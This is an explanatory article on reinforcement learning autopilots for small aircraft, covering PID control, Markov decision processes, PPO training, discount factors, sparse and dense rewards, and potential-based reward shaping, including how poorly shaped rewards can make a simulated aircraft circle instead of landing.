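# Reinforcement learning autopilots: reward design, simulation training and flight safety

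## How a learning autopilot works

A reinforcement learning autopilot is a flight controller that a computer program develops by trial and error, usually in a simulator, instead of an engineer writing the control rules by hand. The designers supply a formula that gives each moment of flight a numerical score, called the reward, and the program adjusts the controller to collect as much reward as possible. The trained controller is ordinary flight software that reads the sensors and sends commands to the control surfaces and motor many times a second.

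A learning autopilot might have to hold a small fixed-wing aircraft at a set height and heading at 20 m/s and then land it, acting 25 times a second. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar controller, trained entirely in simulation for a 4.9 kg model Cessna with a wingspan of 2.1 metres. The aircraft flies at about 21 m/s, and the controller also acts 25 times a second.

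### What a conventional autopilot does

An autopilot works in layers. Guidance compares where the aircraft is with where it should be and calculates an attitude (a roll angle and a pitch angle) that will bring it back. Attitude control calculates how to deflect the control surfaces to reach that attitude. The actuators, which are small servo motors plus the propeller motor, carry out the commands. Suppose the example aircraft points 5 degrees left of its set heading. Fixed-wing aircraft turn by banking, so guidance commands perhaps 10 degrees of right roll. Attitude control moves the ailerons until the wings have tilted that far, and guidance reduces the commanded roll as the heading error shrinks. The autopilot controls height in much the same way, using pitch and throttle.

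Most conventional autopilots do this with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. The controller computes an error *e*, the wanted value minus the measured one, and sets its output *u* from three terms:

u = K_P · e + K_I · ∫e dt + K_D · de/dt

The proportional term applies a larger correction when the error is larger. The integral term adds up the error over time, so a small persistent offset, say from a slightly bent wing, eventually produces enough correction to remove it. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the motion so the aircraft doesn't swing past its target. The three gains K are constants that an engineer tunes.

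Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, give the equations for the open-source autopilot ArduPlane, which nests one control loop inside another. The outer loop turns an angle error into a target rotation rate. If the aircraft should bank 10 degrees and is banking 4, the target roll rate is 6 degrees times a gain. The inner loop compares that rate with the measured one and sets the ailerons from the difference, its running sum, and a term proportional to the target rate. The measured rate is subtracted, so it damps the motion as the derivative term would.

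Some of ArduPlane's corrections come directly from flight mechanics. An aircraft must keep rotating about its pitch axis to hold its pitch angle in a banked turn, and ArduPlane calculates the required rate, which is about 8 degrees per second for a 30-degree bank at 20 m/s. It also scales the gains with airspeed, because control surfaces have more effect in faster air. The proportional gain produces about twice as much deflection for a given rate error at 14 m/s as at 20 m/s. An engineer can tell what each of these constants means from the equation.

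A learned controller can replace one layer of the autopilot or several. Bøhn and colleagues replaced only the attitude layer and kept ArduPlane's guidance, which determines where the aircraft goes. Marquis and colleagues trained a single network that maps position errors directly to elevator, aileron, rudder and throttle commands. The example aircraft's controller also replaces several layers.

### One cycle of the loop

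In reinforcement learning, the controller is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. The environment here consists of the airframe, sensors, servos and air, whether real or simulated. The agent and the environment exchange numbers in a loop that repeats every 0.04 seconds, during which the example aircraft travels 80 centimetres.

Suppose an aircraft is set to fly at 100 metres but is at 97 metres and points 5 degrees left of its set heading. The agent receives an observation containing these two errors, the airspeed, the roll and pitch angles, the rotation rates and the last commands it sent. Its policy, the rule that turns an observation into an action, maps these numbers to four commands, one each for the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle. The servos move, the air pushes on the deflected surfaces, and 0.04 seconds later the aircraft is in a new state,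 at 97.02 metres and climbing.

The autopilot then receives a reward. A crude formula might give one point per step, minus 0.1 points per metre of height error and 0.02 points per degree of heading error. Under this formula, the old state scored 0.600 and the new one scores 0.602. This kind of reward is called dense because it changes with almost every change in the flying, whereas a reward given only for a safe touchdown would be sparse. The cycle then starts again.

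The gain of 0.002 is tiny, and some of it comes from commands that the agent gave a second earlier. Raising the elevator first pitches the nose up, then changes the lift, then builds a climb, so the effect of one action is spread over dozens of steps and mixed with the effects of all the others. Working out which actions caused a gain is a large part of the method's difficulty.

Marquis and Farhood (2026) used the same model Cessna, also at 25 actions a second, in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their basic observation has 34 numbers, including the errors in position, attitude and rotation rate, the previous command, and how close each control is to its limit. The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and computing one action takes about 14,000 arithmetic operations. A Raspberry Pi,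 a cheap hobby computer, manages around a billion a second, so it can easily run the finished policy on board, and the effort goes into training.

### States, policy and return

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which Bøhn and colleagues write as five components (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S, the set of states the aircraft and its surroundings can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent, here all combinations of the four commands;
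- T, the transition function, which gives the next state from the present state and action (with gusts, it gives the probabilities of the possible next states);
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*;
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that reduces the weight of a reward with each further step.

"Markov" means that the present state and action fix the odds for what happens next, regardless of earlier history. The complete physical state of the aircraft and air would meet that condition, but an observation doesn't, because no sensor on a small aircraft measures the gust it is about to meet. Bøhn and colleagues therefore fed the policy its last ten sets of measurements. When they gave a plain network only the latest set, it never learned to hold the target attitude consistently in the training time they considered. The same kind of network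 with the history did about as well as their final design. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) names recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step, as the other usual remedy.

The policy π_θ(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*, where θ is the set of adjustable weights in the network. During training, the network outputs an average command for each control, and the agent draws its actual command at random around that average. Bøhn and colleagues switched the randomness off in their flight tests.

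An episode is one training run, from a starting state to a time limit or to a termination condition such as a crash. Its return G is the discounted sum of the rewards:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γᵀ·r_T

Training looks for the weights θ that maximize the expected value of G over starting states, gusts and the policy's own random draws. Because the objective includes nothing else, training does not favor behavior the designers want unless that behavior is reflected in G.

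### How far ahead the agent looks

The discount factor looks like a technical detail, but at 25 steps a second it decides whether a landing counts for anything. A common rule of thumb puts the look-ahead at 1/(1 − γ) steps. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, or 4 seconds. For γ = 0.999 it is 1,000 steps, or 40 seconds. These are the weights that a reward carries at various distances:

| Time until the reward | Steps | Weight with γ = 0.99 | Weight with γ = 0.999 |
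| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 4 seconds | 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 seconds | 250 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 1,500 | 0.0000003 | 0.22 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward for landing one minute from now shrinks to about 3 parts in 10 million of its nominal value. Level flight over that minute, rewarded at one point per step, has a discounted sum of 100, so a landing bonus would have to be about 350 million points to match it. With a factor of 0.999, the same minute of level flight is worth 777 points, and a bonus of about 3,500 matches it. Penalties shrink in the same way. With a factor of 0.99, a stall 10 seconds away counts for only 8 per cent of its nominal penalty.

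Marquis and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 with steps of 0.04 seconds, which gave their agent a horizon of exactly 4 seconds. That seems adequate for following a path, where an error shows up within a second or two and correcting it improves the reward soon after. It would be a poor choice for planning an approach to a runway. The horizon in seconds depends on the step length as well as the discount factor. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, also trained several controllers with 0.99, but for one of their test systems they used steps of 0.1 seconds, which gives a horizon of 10 seconds.

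Setting γ very close to 1 makes the effect of any single elevator movement harder to isolate, because the return then includes the effects of gusts and random trial actions over thousands of steps.

### How training improves the policy

Nobody can solve for the best θ directly, so the agent improves its policy a little at a time from recorded flights. One way to do this is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts PPO among the most popular on-policy algorithms, which learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. *FALCON-S* (2026) lists work on fixed-wing attitude and altitude control that uses PPO or relatives of an older algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient.

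PPO is a policy-gradient method. The agent flies a batch of steps with its current policy, whose random draws make it try slightly different commands in similar situations. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the return from any state. For each step, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much the return after the action exceeded the value function's prediction. If the agent pulls the elevator a little further than its average and the aircraft regains height faster than predicted, the advantage is positive, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make that command more likely in that situation. A negative advantage makes the command less likely. One step is weak evidence because an updraught could have caused the same gain, but the effects of luck tend to cancel over thousands of steps.

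The word "proximal" refers to a brake on this process. A batch of data tells the algorithm about policies close to the one that produced it and rather little about distant ones. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between the new and old probability of each recorded action, and maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and clip(…) holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that worked well earns no further credit once the update has made it 20 per cent more likely. Taking the smaller of the two values makes the estimate pessimistic: the formula ignores a large change in probability where it would improve the score, and counts it in full where it would make the score worse.

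Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result in the comparison. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any penalty, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than the random one it started from.

Training takes many hours of simulated flight. Marquis and colleagues ran eight simulated aircraft in parallel for 2,048 steps each before every update to the controller, which comes to about 11 minutes of flight. Their best controller took 1,000 of these rounds, or roughly 182 hours.

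*Soft actor-critic* is the other common choice. It is off-policy, so it stores old data and learns from them repeatedly. It also adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, which keeps the agent trying alternatives. Bøhn and colleagues chose it because it needs less data, and because a policy that learns to cope with its own random disturbances tends to cope better with those of the real world. They report a flightworthy attitude controller after 10,000 steps at 50 a second, a little over three minutes of simulated flight. This figure excludes the 100 seconds of random actions they used to fill the store before training. Comparing three minutes with 182 hours overstates the algorithm's contribution, however, because the tasks differed. Holding a roll and a pitch angle is much easier than following a path through wind, and Marquis and colleagues also trained against an adversary, a second learning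 program that altered the simulated aerodynamics to make the task as hard as possible.

### Why trial and error is a problem in flight

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Flight control is safety-critical because an aircraft that loses it can crash.

Reinforcement learning is poorly suited to such systems, because the agent learns that an action is bad by taking it or something close to it. The network starts with arbitrary weights, so its first commands are arbitrary too. In a simulator, these commands do no damage. Marquis and Farhood ended a training episode early when the aircraft strayed 25 metres from its path, and the next one began with an intact aircraft. A real aircraft can't be reset this way, and even a policy that already flies well must keep trying variations to improve.

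Averaging returns across episodes creates another problem, even in a simulator. Suppose an aggressive way of flying earns 2 per cent more return than a gentle one but crashes once in 1,000 episodes, and the crash wipes out that episode's return. The aggressive policy's average return is still about 1.9 per cent higher, so training will favour it, although most people who have to fly under its control would prefer the gentle one.

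Bøhn and colleagues say one of the main reasons control engineers have been slow to adopt reinforcement learning is that it lacks safety guarantees and its operating limits are hard to state. They see this problem both while the agent learns and afterwards. They trained their own agent in simulation, then installed a frozen policy, one that no longer learns, on the aircraft. An onboard switch let the pilot take over at any moment, and the pilot flew every take-off and landing. They suggest that an agent that needs only minutes of data could one day learn on the real aircraft with a pilot standing by, but this remains a conjecture. Training in simulation also has a drawback, because the simulated aircraft doesn't exactly match the real one.

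### The case for learning, and the control engineer's objection

Much of the argument for learning a controller rests on the limits of linear control. A linear controller doubles its correction when the error doubles, which works well near steady level flight. Farther from steady level flight, the aerodynamics are nonlinear, roll and pitch affect each other, the control surfaces reach their stops, and for a small aircraft the wind can be a large fraction of the airspeed. A neural network can represent a nonlinear rule and can learn it without anyone deriving it from equations.

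Marquis and colleagues offer some evidence that this helps. Over 1,000 simulated flights with random errors in the aerodynamic model, their learned controller strayed from the path by 2.29 metres on average, compared with 4.98 metres for a controller designed by model-based methods. They add that the result reflects their set-up and tuning and that nobody should generalise from it.

Reinforcement learning saves designers the work of deriving a control law from a model of the aircraft, but they still have to build the model. Although the learning algorithm needs no equations of motion, the simulator does, and Bøhn and colleagues point out that the simulator's accuracy strongly affects how well the policy carries over to the aircraft.

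Damage such as a jammed rudder changes how the aircraft responds, perhaps within a second. Conventional adaptive controllers adjust their own gains in flight, but *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* notes that their guarantees typically assume constant or slowly varying parameters. Marquis and Farhood trained policies on simulated aircraft with a jammed aileron or rudder, telling the policy which surface had jammed and at what angle. All the policies they compared kept the aircraft stable when a surface stuck in one position. They then tested a failure not included in training, a rudder that jumped about for up to ten seconds. The plain network strayed by as much as 160 metres, while two designs in which a second network adjusts the first according to the fault stayed within 30 metres. So learning can cover damage that the designers thought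 to simulate, but beyond that the outcome depends heavily on details of the network whose importance few people would have predicted.

For a linear controller and a linear model of the aircraft, an engineer can prove before the first flight that the system is stable, meaning that any small disturbance will die away, and can calculate how wrong the model may be before the proof fails. One such measure is the gain margin, the factor by which the response to a command can grow before the system starts to oscillate out of control. Agyei and colleagues compared four learned controllers with a classical one on a standard test problem, two masses joined by a spring. The classical controller had a gain margin of 21 decibels, a factor of about 11. The learned ones had between 1.4 and 2.9 decibels, so an increase of 18 to 39 per cent would destabilise them. Such small margins would be alarming in an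 aircraft, because the force on a control surface grows with the square of the airspeed, and speeding up from 20 to 24 m/s raises it by 44 per cent. The learned controllers did tolerate longer delays than the classical one on the same problem.

Agyei and colleagues also found a case in which learned controllers did better than a classical one. They simulated an underwater vehicle with limits on its rudder's angle and speed, and added dynamics missing from the model. The classical controller produced growing oscillations because its integral term kept accumulating error that the rudder could not correct. All four learned controllers settled, with overshoots of 20 to 58 per cent, though none had trained for these conditions. Engineers have standard protections against this build-up, so I would read the test as evidence against unprotected linear controllers more than against classical control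 in general. Overall, Agyei and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers' performance was "not significantly better" than that of simple state feedback, in which each command is a fixed weighted sum of the measured states. They leave formal guarantees to future work.

A learned controller is also harder to inspect. Bøhn and colleagues changed one input to theirs at a time around level flight and recording how the output moved. Its response to a roll error was somewhat weaker than ArduPlane's and its response to a pitch error about three times as strong, and they took the broad similarity as a reason to trust it more. They also found that, unlike ArduPlane, the network had not learned to scale its commands with airspeed. Anyone can check this in ArduPlane by reading one line of the control law, but checking the network took an experiment, which covered only conditions near level flight.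 Bøhn and colleagues caution that the network's use of past measurements limits what such an analysis can establish. Anyone who has to certify the controller faces the same limit.

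## Dense and sparse rewards

A dense reward changes with almost any change in how the aircraft flies. The crude formula for the example aircraft is dense, since it gives one point per step and subtracts 0.1 per metre of height error and 0.02 per degree of heading error. Bøhn and colleagues define a sparse reward as one that is nonzero only for some subset of the states. Two quite different arrangements fit that definition.

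A *terminal reward* is zero until the episode ends, and then depends on how it ends. The agent might receive one point for a safe touchdown and nothing otherwise. In a one-minute approach at 25 steps a second, the first 1,499 of the 1,500 rewards are zero whatever the agent does.

A *band reward* is available at every step, but only while the error stays inside a tolerance. The agent might earn one point for each step with the height within 2 metres and the heading within 3 degrees of their targets. An agent that flies well collects this reward 25 times a second, so in good flight it is hardly rare. It is sparse because most states earn nothing, and because it ignores differences within the band and outside it:

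| Height error | Heading error | Dense reward | Band reward | Terminal reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m | 5° | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 m | 5° | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 2° | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 m | 0° | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |

Some dense rewards are nearly flat when the aircraft is far from its path. Marquis and Farhood reward their model Cessna for each component of its position using exp(−0.37·|e|), where e is the error in metres. The reward is 0.69 at 1 metre, 0.33 at 3 metres and 0.02 at 10 metres. An aircraft 10 metres off its path gains only about 1 per cent of the maximum reward by coming a metre closer, and gusts can easily mask a difference of that size.

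### Why an untrained agent may never land

With a terminal reward, the agent gets one number for a minute of flying in which it chose 6,000 commands (four per step). Some of those commands helped, some did harm and most made no difference. Working out which were which is the problem of credit assignment, and the agent can do it only by comparing many complete landings. Dense rewards have the same problem, but the useful evidence arrives within a second or two of the command.

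That assumes it has some landings to compare. An untrained policy draws its commands at random around arbitrary averages, and since the aircraft takes much longer than 0.04 seconds to respond, most of the random variation cancels out. The aircraft flies roughly as if someone had fixed the controls in arbitrary positions and shaken them a little. Suppose a landing consists of ten stretches of six seconds, and the untrained agent has a 1-in-4 chance of finishing each stretch still able to land. These odds are invented and probably generous. The agent would then land once in about a million attempts, or once in about two years of simulated flight. Marquis and colleagues trained their best controller for about 182 hours, in which time this agent would have about a 1 per cent chance of landing even once.

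Every episode returns zero until the first landing, so the value function learns to predict zero, and the advantage of every action is then zero. This gives PPO no basis for making any command more or less likely. The agent can't learn from a reward it has never received, which is known as the exploration problem.

Designers can make a sparse landing reward easier to learn from by starting some episodes two seconds from touchdown, where even clumsy flying sometimes succeeds, and moving the start further away as the agent improves. They can also use reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward that guide the agent towards the landing.

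### Circling for points

Suppose the designers give the example aircraft 500 points for landing and, as guidance, one point for every metre it gains towards the runway, with no deduction for metres lost. An aircraft that flies a circle 200 metres across beside the runway gains 200 metres on one half of the circle and loses them on the other, so it earns 200 points per circuit. At 20 m/s, each circuit takes 31 seconds and requires a bank of about 22 degrees, which is a normal manoeuvre.

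An agent just short of the runway can land, which earns 500 points and ends the episode, or fly three more circuits, which earns 600 points and still lets it land afterwards. If the agent doesn't discount later rewards, its best policy is to circle for as long as the time limit allows. In a ten-minute episode that starts 1,000 metres out, landing directly earns 1,500 points, while circling the whole time without landing earns about 3,800.

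Discounting can hide this fault. With a discount factor of 0.999, delaying the landing by one circuit cuts the landing bonus to 46 per cent of its value. Landing at once is worth 500 points and circling once before landing is worth about 340, so the agent lands. Circling becomes the better choice only when the agent looks ahead further than about a minute and a half. A designer who raises the discount factor to give a distant landing more weight could therefore make a harmless guidance term harmful without changing the reward.

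Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into the same problem when they trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

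*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), reduces the bicycle to a chain of states with a goal worth 100 points at one end. The agent loses one point for every step and gains three for each step in the right direction, so a step forward and a step back together gain it one point. With no discounting and no time limit, it can repeat these two steps until it has earned more than the goal is worth, so raising the goal's value to 1,000 points or a million doesn't help.

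### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this sort to the mathematical form of the added reward, and identified a form that avoids them. The designers choose a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, higher for states they think more promising. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

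F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

It gains by moving to a state with higher potential and pays the gain back when it leaves. Over an episode of N steps, which passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹·[γ·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)]

The quantity γ·Φ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the corresponding quantity for every later state except the last. The sum telescopes, as mathematicians say, and the shaped return G′ differs from the original return G only by what is left at the two ends:

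G′ = G + γᴺ·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) adds the same amount to the return of every policy. If the other leftover term, γᴺ·Φ(s_N), is zero, shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the best one stays the best. In a task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

Klassen's slides give the proof for single decisions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a decision through the value of the next one:

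Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ·max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γ·Φ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is again a Bellman equation, with the shaped reward in place of R and Q − Φ in place of Q. So the values in the shaped problem are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the best action in each state stays the same. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any fixed policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. In practice this matters more than the theorem about the best policy, since training on a real control problem rarely finds the exact optimum.

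If Φ is minus the distance to the runway in metres and there is no discounting, the example aircraft earns a point for every metre it moves closer and loses a point for every metre it moves away, so each circuit earns zero. Every route from 1,000 metres out to touchdown earns 1,000 points from shaping plus 500 for landing, however indirect it is. In the bicycle chain, if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forward followed by a step back loses two points in total, the same as without shaping.

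The result still holds with discounting, although single steps around a cycle can have positive shaping rewards. For this reason, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. With γ = 0.999, an aircraft orbiting the runway at a constant 1,000 metres earns −999 + 1,000 = 1 point at every step, or 25 points a second. The discounted sum of those points over an endless orbit is 1,000, the same as the shaping total for a landing. Adding up the raw rewards in a training log would therefore make circling look better than it is, because shaping gives it no advantage over landing in the discounted return that training maximises.

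Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping reward of a different form will make a worse policy look best in some task. These other rewards therefore lack the general guarantee, but a designer who knows how a particular aircraft moves may still be able to show that a given term is harmless for it.

### What happens when the episode ends

The guarantee depends on the leftover term γᴺ·Φ(s_N), which varies because flight training episodes end in many different states. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added. No step follows the final state to subtract its potential, so that potential must be zero.

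Suppose the example aircraft earns 500 points for a landing, loses 500 for a crash and gets nothing if it is still flying at the time limit. It is 100 metres from the runway in a strong crosswind. It can try to land, with probability p of success, or fly to a safe holding position 1,000 metres away and stay there until the time limit. Without shaping or discounting, trying to land earns more on average only if p is above one half.

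Now the designers add Φ = −distance and forget about the final state:

| Outcome | No shaping | Shaping, final potential left as it is | Shaping, final potential set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe landing | 500 | 600 | 600 |
| Crash at the runway | −500 | −400 | −400 |
| Safe wait 1,000 m away | 0 | −900 | 100 |

If the final potential stays as it is, a certain crash at the runway scores 500 points more than waiting safely, so the best policy is to attempt the landing in any wind. Setting the final potential to zero gives the waiting aircraft 1,000 points on its last step. This can look like an error in a log, but it cancels the points the aircraft lost while flying away from the runway. All three outcomes then score 100 points more than they did originally, and attempting the landing is again better than waiting only if p exceeds one half.

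The leftover's effect in a long episode depends on the discount factor. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that practical training always cuts episodes off at a finite length, so the return depends on where the agent is at the cutoff. For an aircraft 1,000 metres from the runway after one minute, the leftover is about 223 points with γ = 0.999 and a negligible 0.0003 points with γ = 0.99. An aircraft that crashes after two seconds has a large leftover with either discount factor.

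However, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when a task gives a reward only at the goal, zeroing the final potential gives every episode that fails to reach the goal the same return. An aircraft that crashed 50 metres from the runway scores the same as one that crashed straight after the start, although the designers added shaping to tell such failures apart. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* therefore does not zero the final potentials, and gives up the simple guarantee that zeroing provides.

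### How potential-based shaping helps at all

Shaping can still help the agent learn even if it leaves the order of policies unchanged and failed episodes equal. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared two learners that estimate Q, one that receives shaping rewards and one that receives none but whose initial estimates already include the potential. Wiewiora proved that both make the same updates throughout learning. The potential therefore works like a first guess at how good each state is, which helps while the agent's own estimates are poor and has less influence as they improve.

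The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy. With that potential, the best action in any state has a shaped value of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent can identify the best action from the expected reward of the next step alone, and credit assignment is no longer a problem. A designer who knew the true values would not need to train a policy, but a rough approximation can still help.

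Ng and colleagues built such approximations for small grid worlds. On a grid where each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, they estimated the number of steps remaining by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate. For a grid where the agent must collect numbered flags in order, they based the estimate on how many flags it had already collected.

Landing is more like the flag task than the plain grid. An aircraft alongside the runway threshold but heading the wrong way may be only 150 metres from it, but still has to fly further out, turn and line up before it can land. With Φ = −distance, the agent is penalised throughout the outbound leg. By the theorem, this doesn't change the best policy, but early in training it discourages the manoeuvre the agent needs to discover. A potential that rises with each completed leg of the approach would be a better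 guess.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that robotics has mostly relied on ordinary reward shaping, and that most studies of potential-based shaping have used grid worlds and other small problems.

### A progress reward for racing drones

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained quadrotors to race through gates with a reward that comes close to the potential-based form. One of their policies receives the drone's full state, and its progress reward at each step is

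d_t₋₁ − d_t

where d is the distance in metres to the centre of the next gate. A metre lost costs as much as a metre gained earns, so circling in front of a gate brings essentially nothing. The drone also earns up to 1 point for passing a gate, with less the further it is from the centre, and loses 4 points for a crash. These are sparse rewards, and the progress term fills the gaps between them.

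The progress term isn't strictly potential-based. With Φ = −d, the exact form would be d_t₋₁ − γ·d_t, and Green and colleagues use a discount factor γ below 1. Leaving γ out of the term is arguably better for a race, because a metre gained now then adds more to the return than a metre gained later, which rewards flying fast. The exact form would remove this incentive, since its discounted sum is the same for every route and speed, and only the gate rewards would still encourage a quick lap.

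A complete lap also breaks the rule. The drone returns to where it started after collecting roughly one point per metre of track, and no change in a function of its position and speed could produce that total. The bicycle also collected reward by circling, but in a race, completing laps is the task.

A second policy flies from camera images, and its progress term is deliberately asymmetric. The drone gets the full penalty for metres lost, but its gains are multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how squarely the camera faces the gate. The whole term has a weight of 0.8. If the camera factor is 0.7, backing off one metre loses 0.8 points and regaining it earns 0.56, a net loss of 0.24. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had the opposite asymmetry, with full reward for gains and no penalty for losses. With the camera factor, a loop in front of a gate can at best break even before discounting,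 and a drone that keeps the gate in view earns more from the same flight. However, the drone also loses points when backing away from a gate to line up again is the right decision.

Green and colleagues mainly compared ways of choosing the training tracks, so their results don't measure how much the progress reward contributed.

### Band rewards: two groups with opposite findings

Most of a flight consists of holding a target rather than reaching a goal, and for that the practical choice is between a dense reward and a band reward. Bøhn and colleagues chose a band reward for their attitude controller:

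R = 0.5·B(roll error) + 0.5·B(pitch error) + 0.167·B(roll rate) + 0.167·B(pitch rate)

B is 1 inside the band and 0 outside. The bands extend 3 degrees on either side for the two errors and 4.3 degrees per second for the two rates. The maximum reward is about 1.33 points per step, but no aircraft can receive it at every step because it has to rotate to reach a new target.

They found that the agent learned faster and flew better in the end with this reward than with the shaped rewards they tried. They also argue that this reward is easier to write down and should need less adjustment for another aircraft. The width of the bands mattered little, although wider bands tended to speed up learning and reduce accuracy.

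A band reward doesn't distinguish between errors within the band, so a policy that always flies 2.9 degrees off its roll target earns as much as one that flies exactly on it. The controller of Bøhn and colleagues did hold a persistent offset in flight, but the evidence that the bands caused it is weak. The same controller had no consistent offset in the simulator, where it trained with the same reward, and Bøhn and colleagues tried shaped rewards, among other remedies, without eliminating the error.

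Marquis and Farhood, however, found that most of their path-following policies flew worse with a banded reward than with a dense one. In the banded reward, each component of the position, attitude and rotation-rate error earned 1 point within a tight tolerance, 0.3 within a looser one and nothing beyond that. The exception was a design called FiLM, whose performance hardly changed. It uses a second network to rescale the signals inside the main network according to which control surface has jammed.

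Both findings are brief remarks without figures, so nobody can tell from them how large the differences were. They also come from very different set-ups:

| | Bøhn and colleagues | Marquis and Farhood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Hold roll and pitch angles | Follow a path, sometimes with a jammed surface |
| Algorithm | Soft actor-critic, reusing old data | PPO, using only fresh data |
| Bands | One tolerance per quantity | A tight and a looser tolerance |
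| Finding | Bands better than shaped rewards | Bands worse, except with FiLM |

Neither group investigated the cause, so the explanations below are inferences from the set-ups.

The simplest explanation is that random flight enters an attitude band often and a position band rarely. Bøhn and colleagues drew the initial roll angle evenly from −40 to 40 degrees and the target from −60 to 60, so the aircraft should start within 3 degrees of its target in 5 per cent of episodes. For pitch, the same calculation gives 13 per cent. The initial rotation rates ranged from −60 to 60 degrees per second, so each rate starts inside its band about 7 per cent of the time. Together, these chances mean that an agent that has learned nothing earns some reward at the start of about 29 per cent of its episodes. It also keeps passing through the bands later. An aircraft rolling through its target at 60 degrees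 per second spends a tenth of a second inside the roll band, which is five steps at 50 steps a second.

A target position is much harder to hit by accident. With a tolerance of 1 metre, for example, an aircraft equally likely to be anywhere within 25 metres of the path in cross-section is inside the tolerance 0.16 per cent of the time. Even if it starts on the path, a heading error of 10 degrees carries it sideways at about 3.5 m/s and out of the band in 0.3 seconds. Bøhn and colleagues remark that wider bands sped up learning, which fits this explanation but would also fit others.

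Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Marquis and Farhood also rewarded the agent for keeping attitude and rotation rate within set bands, which random flight should have entered fairly often. But these easier rewards may have discouraged the agent from returning to its path. An aircraft flying parallel to the path, 8 metres to one side, has the right attitude and rates, so it earns those rewards in full. To get back, it has to bank one way and then the other for about four seconds, losing the roll reward for most of that time. The position reward comes only after that, and the training settings they adopted include a discount factor of 0.99, which heavily reduces the value of rewards that far ahead. If both bands earn one point per step, the lost roll reward is worth up to 63 points and the position reward gained afterwards about 37, so staying 8 metres off the path would be the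 better policy. A dense position reward reduces this problem, because the aircraft earns a little more with each metre it recovers.

The learning algorithms may matter as much as the tasks. Bøhn and colleagues used *hindsight experience replay*, which copies stored flight data and replaces the target with one that the aircraft actually reached. If the target was 30 degrees of roll and the aircraft settled at 12, the copy's target becomes 12, which turns a failed attempt into a successful example. With this technique, a band reward is no longer rare. They credit it and a training term that discourages large control deflections with helping the agent quickly discover how to stabilise the aircraft. PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done with the real target, so Marquis and Farhood could not simply have added the same technique. The finding that bands beat shaped rewards may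 therefore hold mainly for algorithms that can relabel their data.

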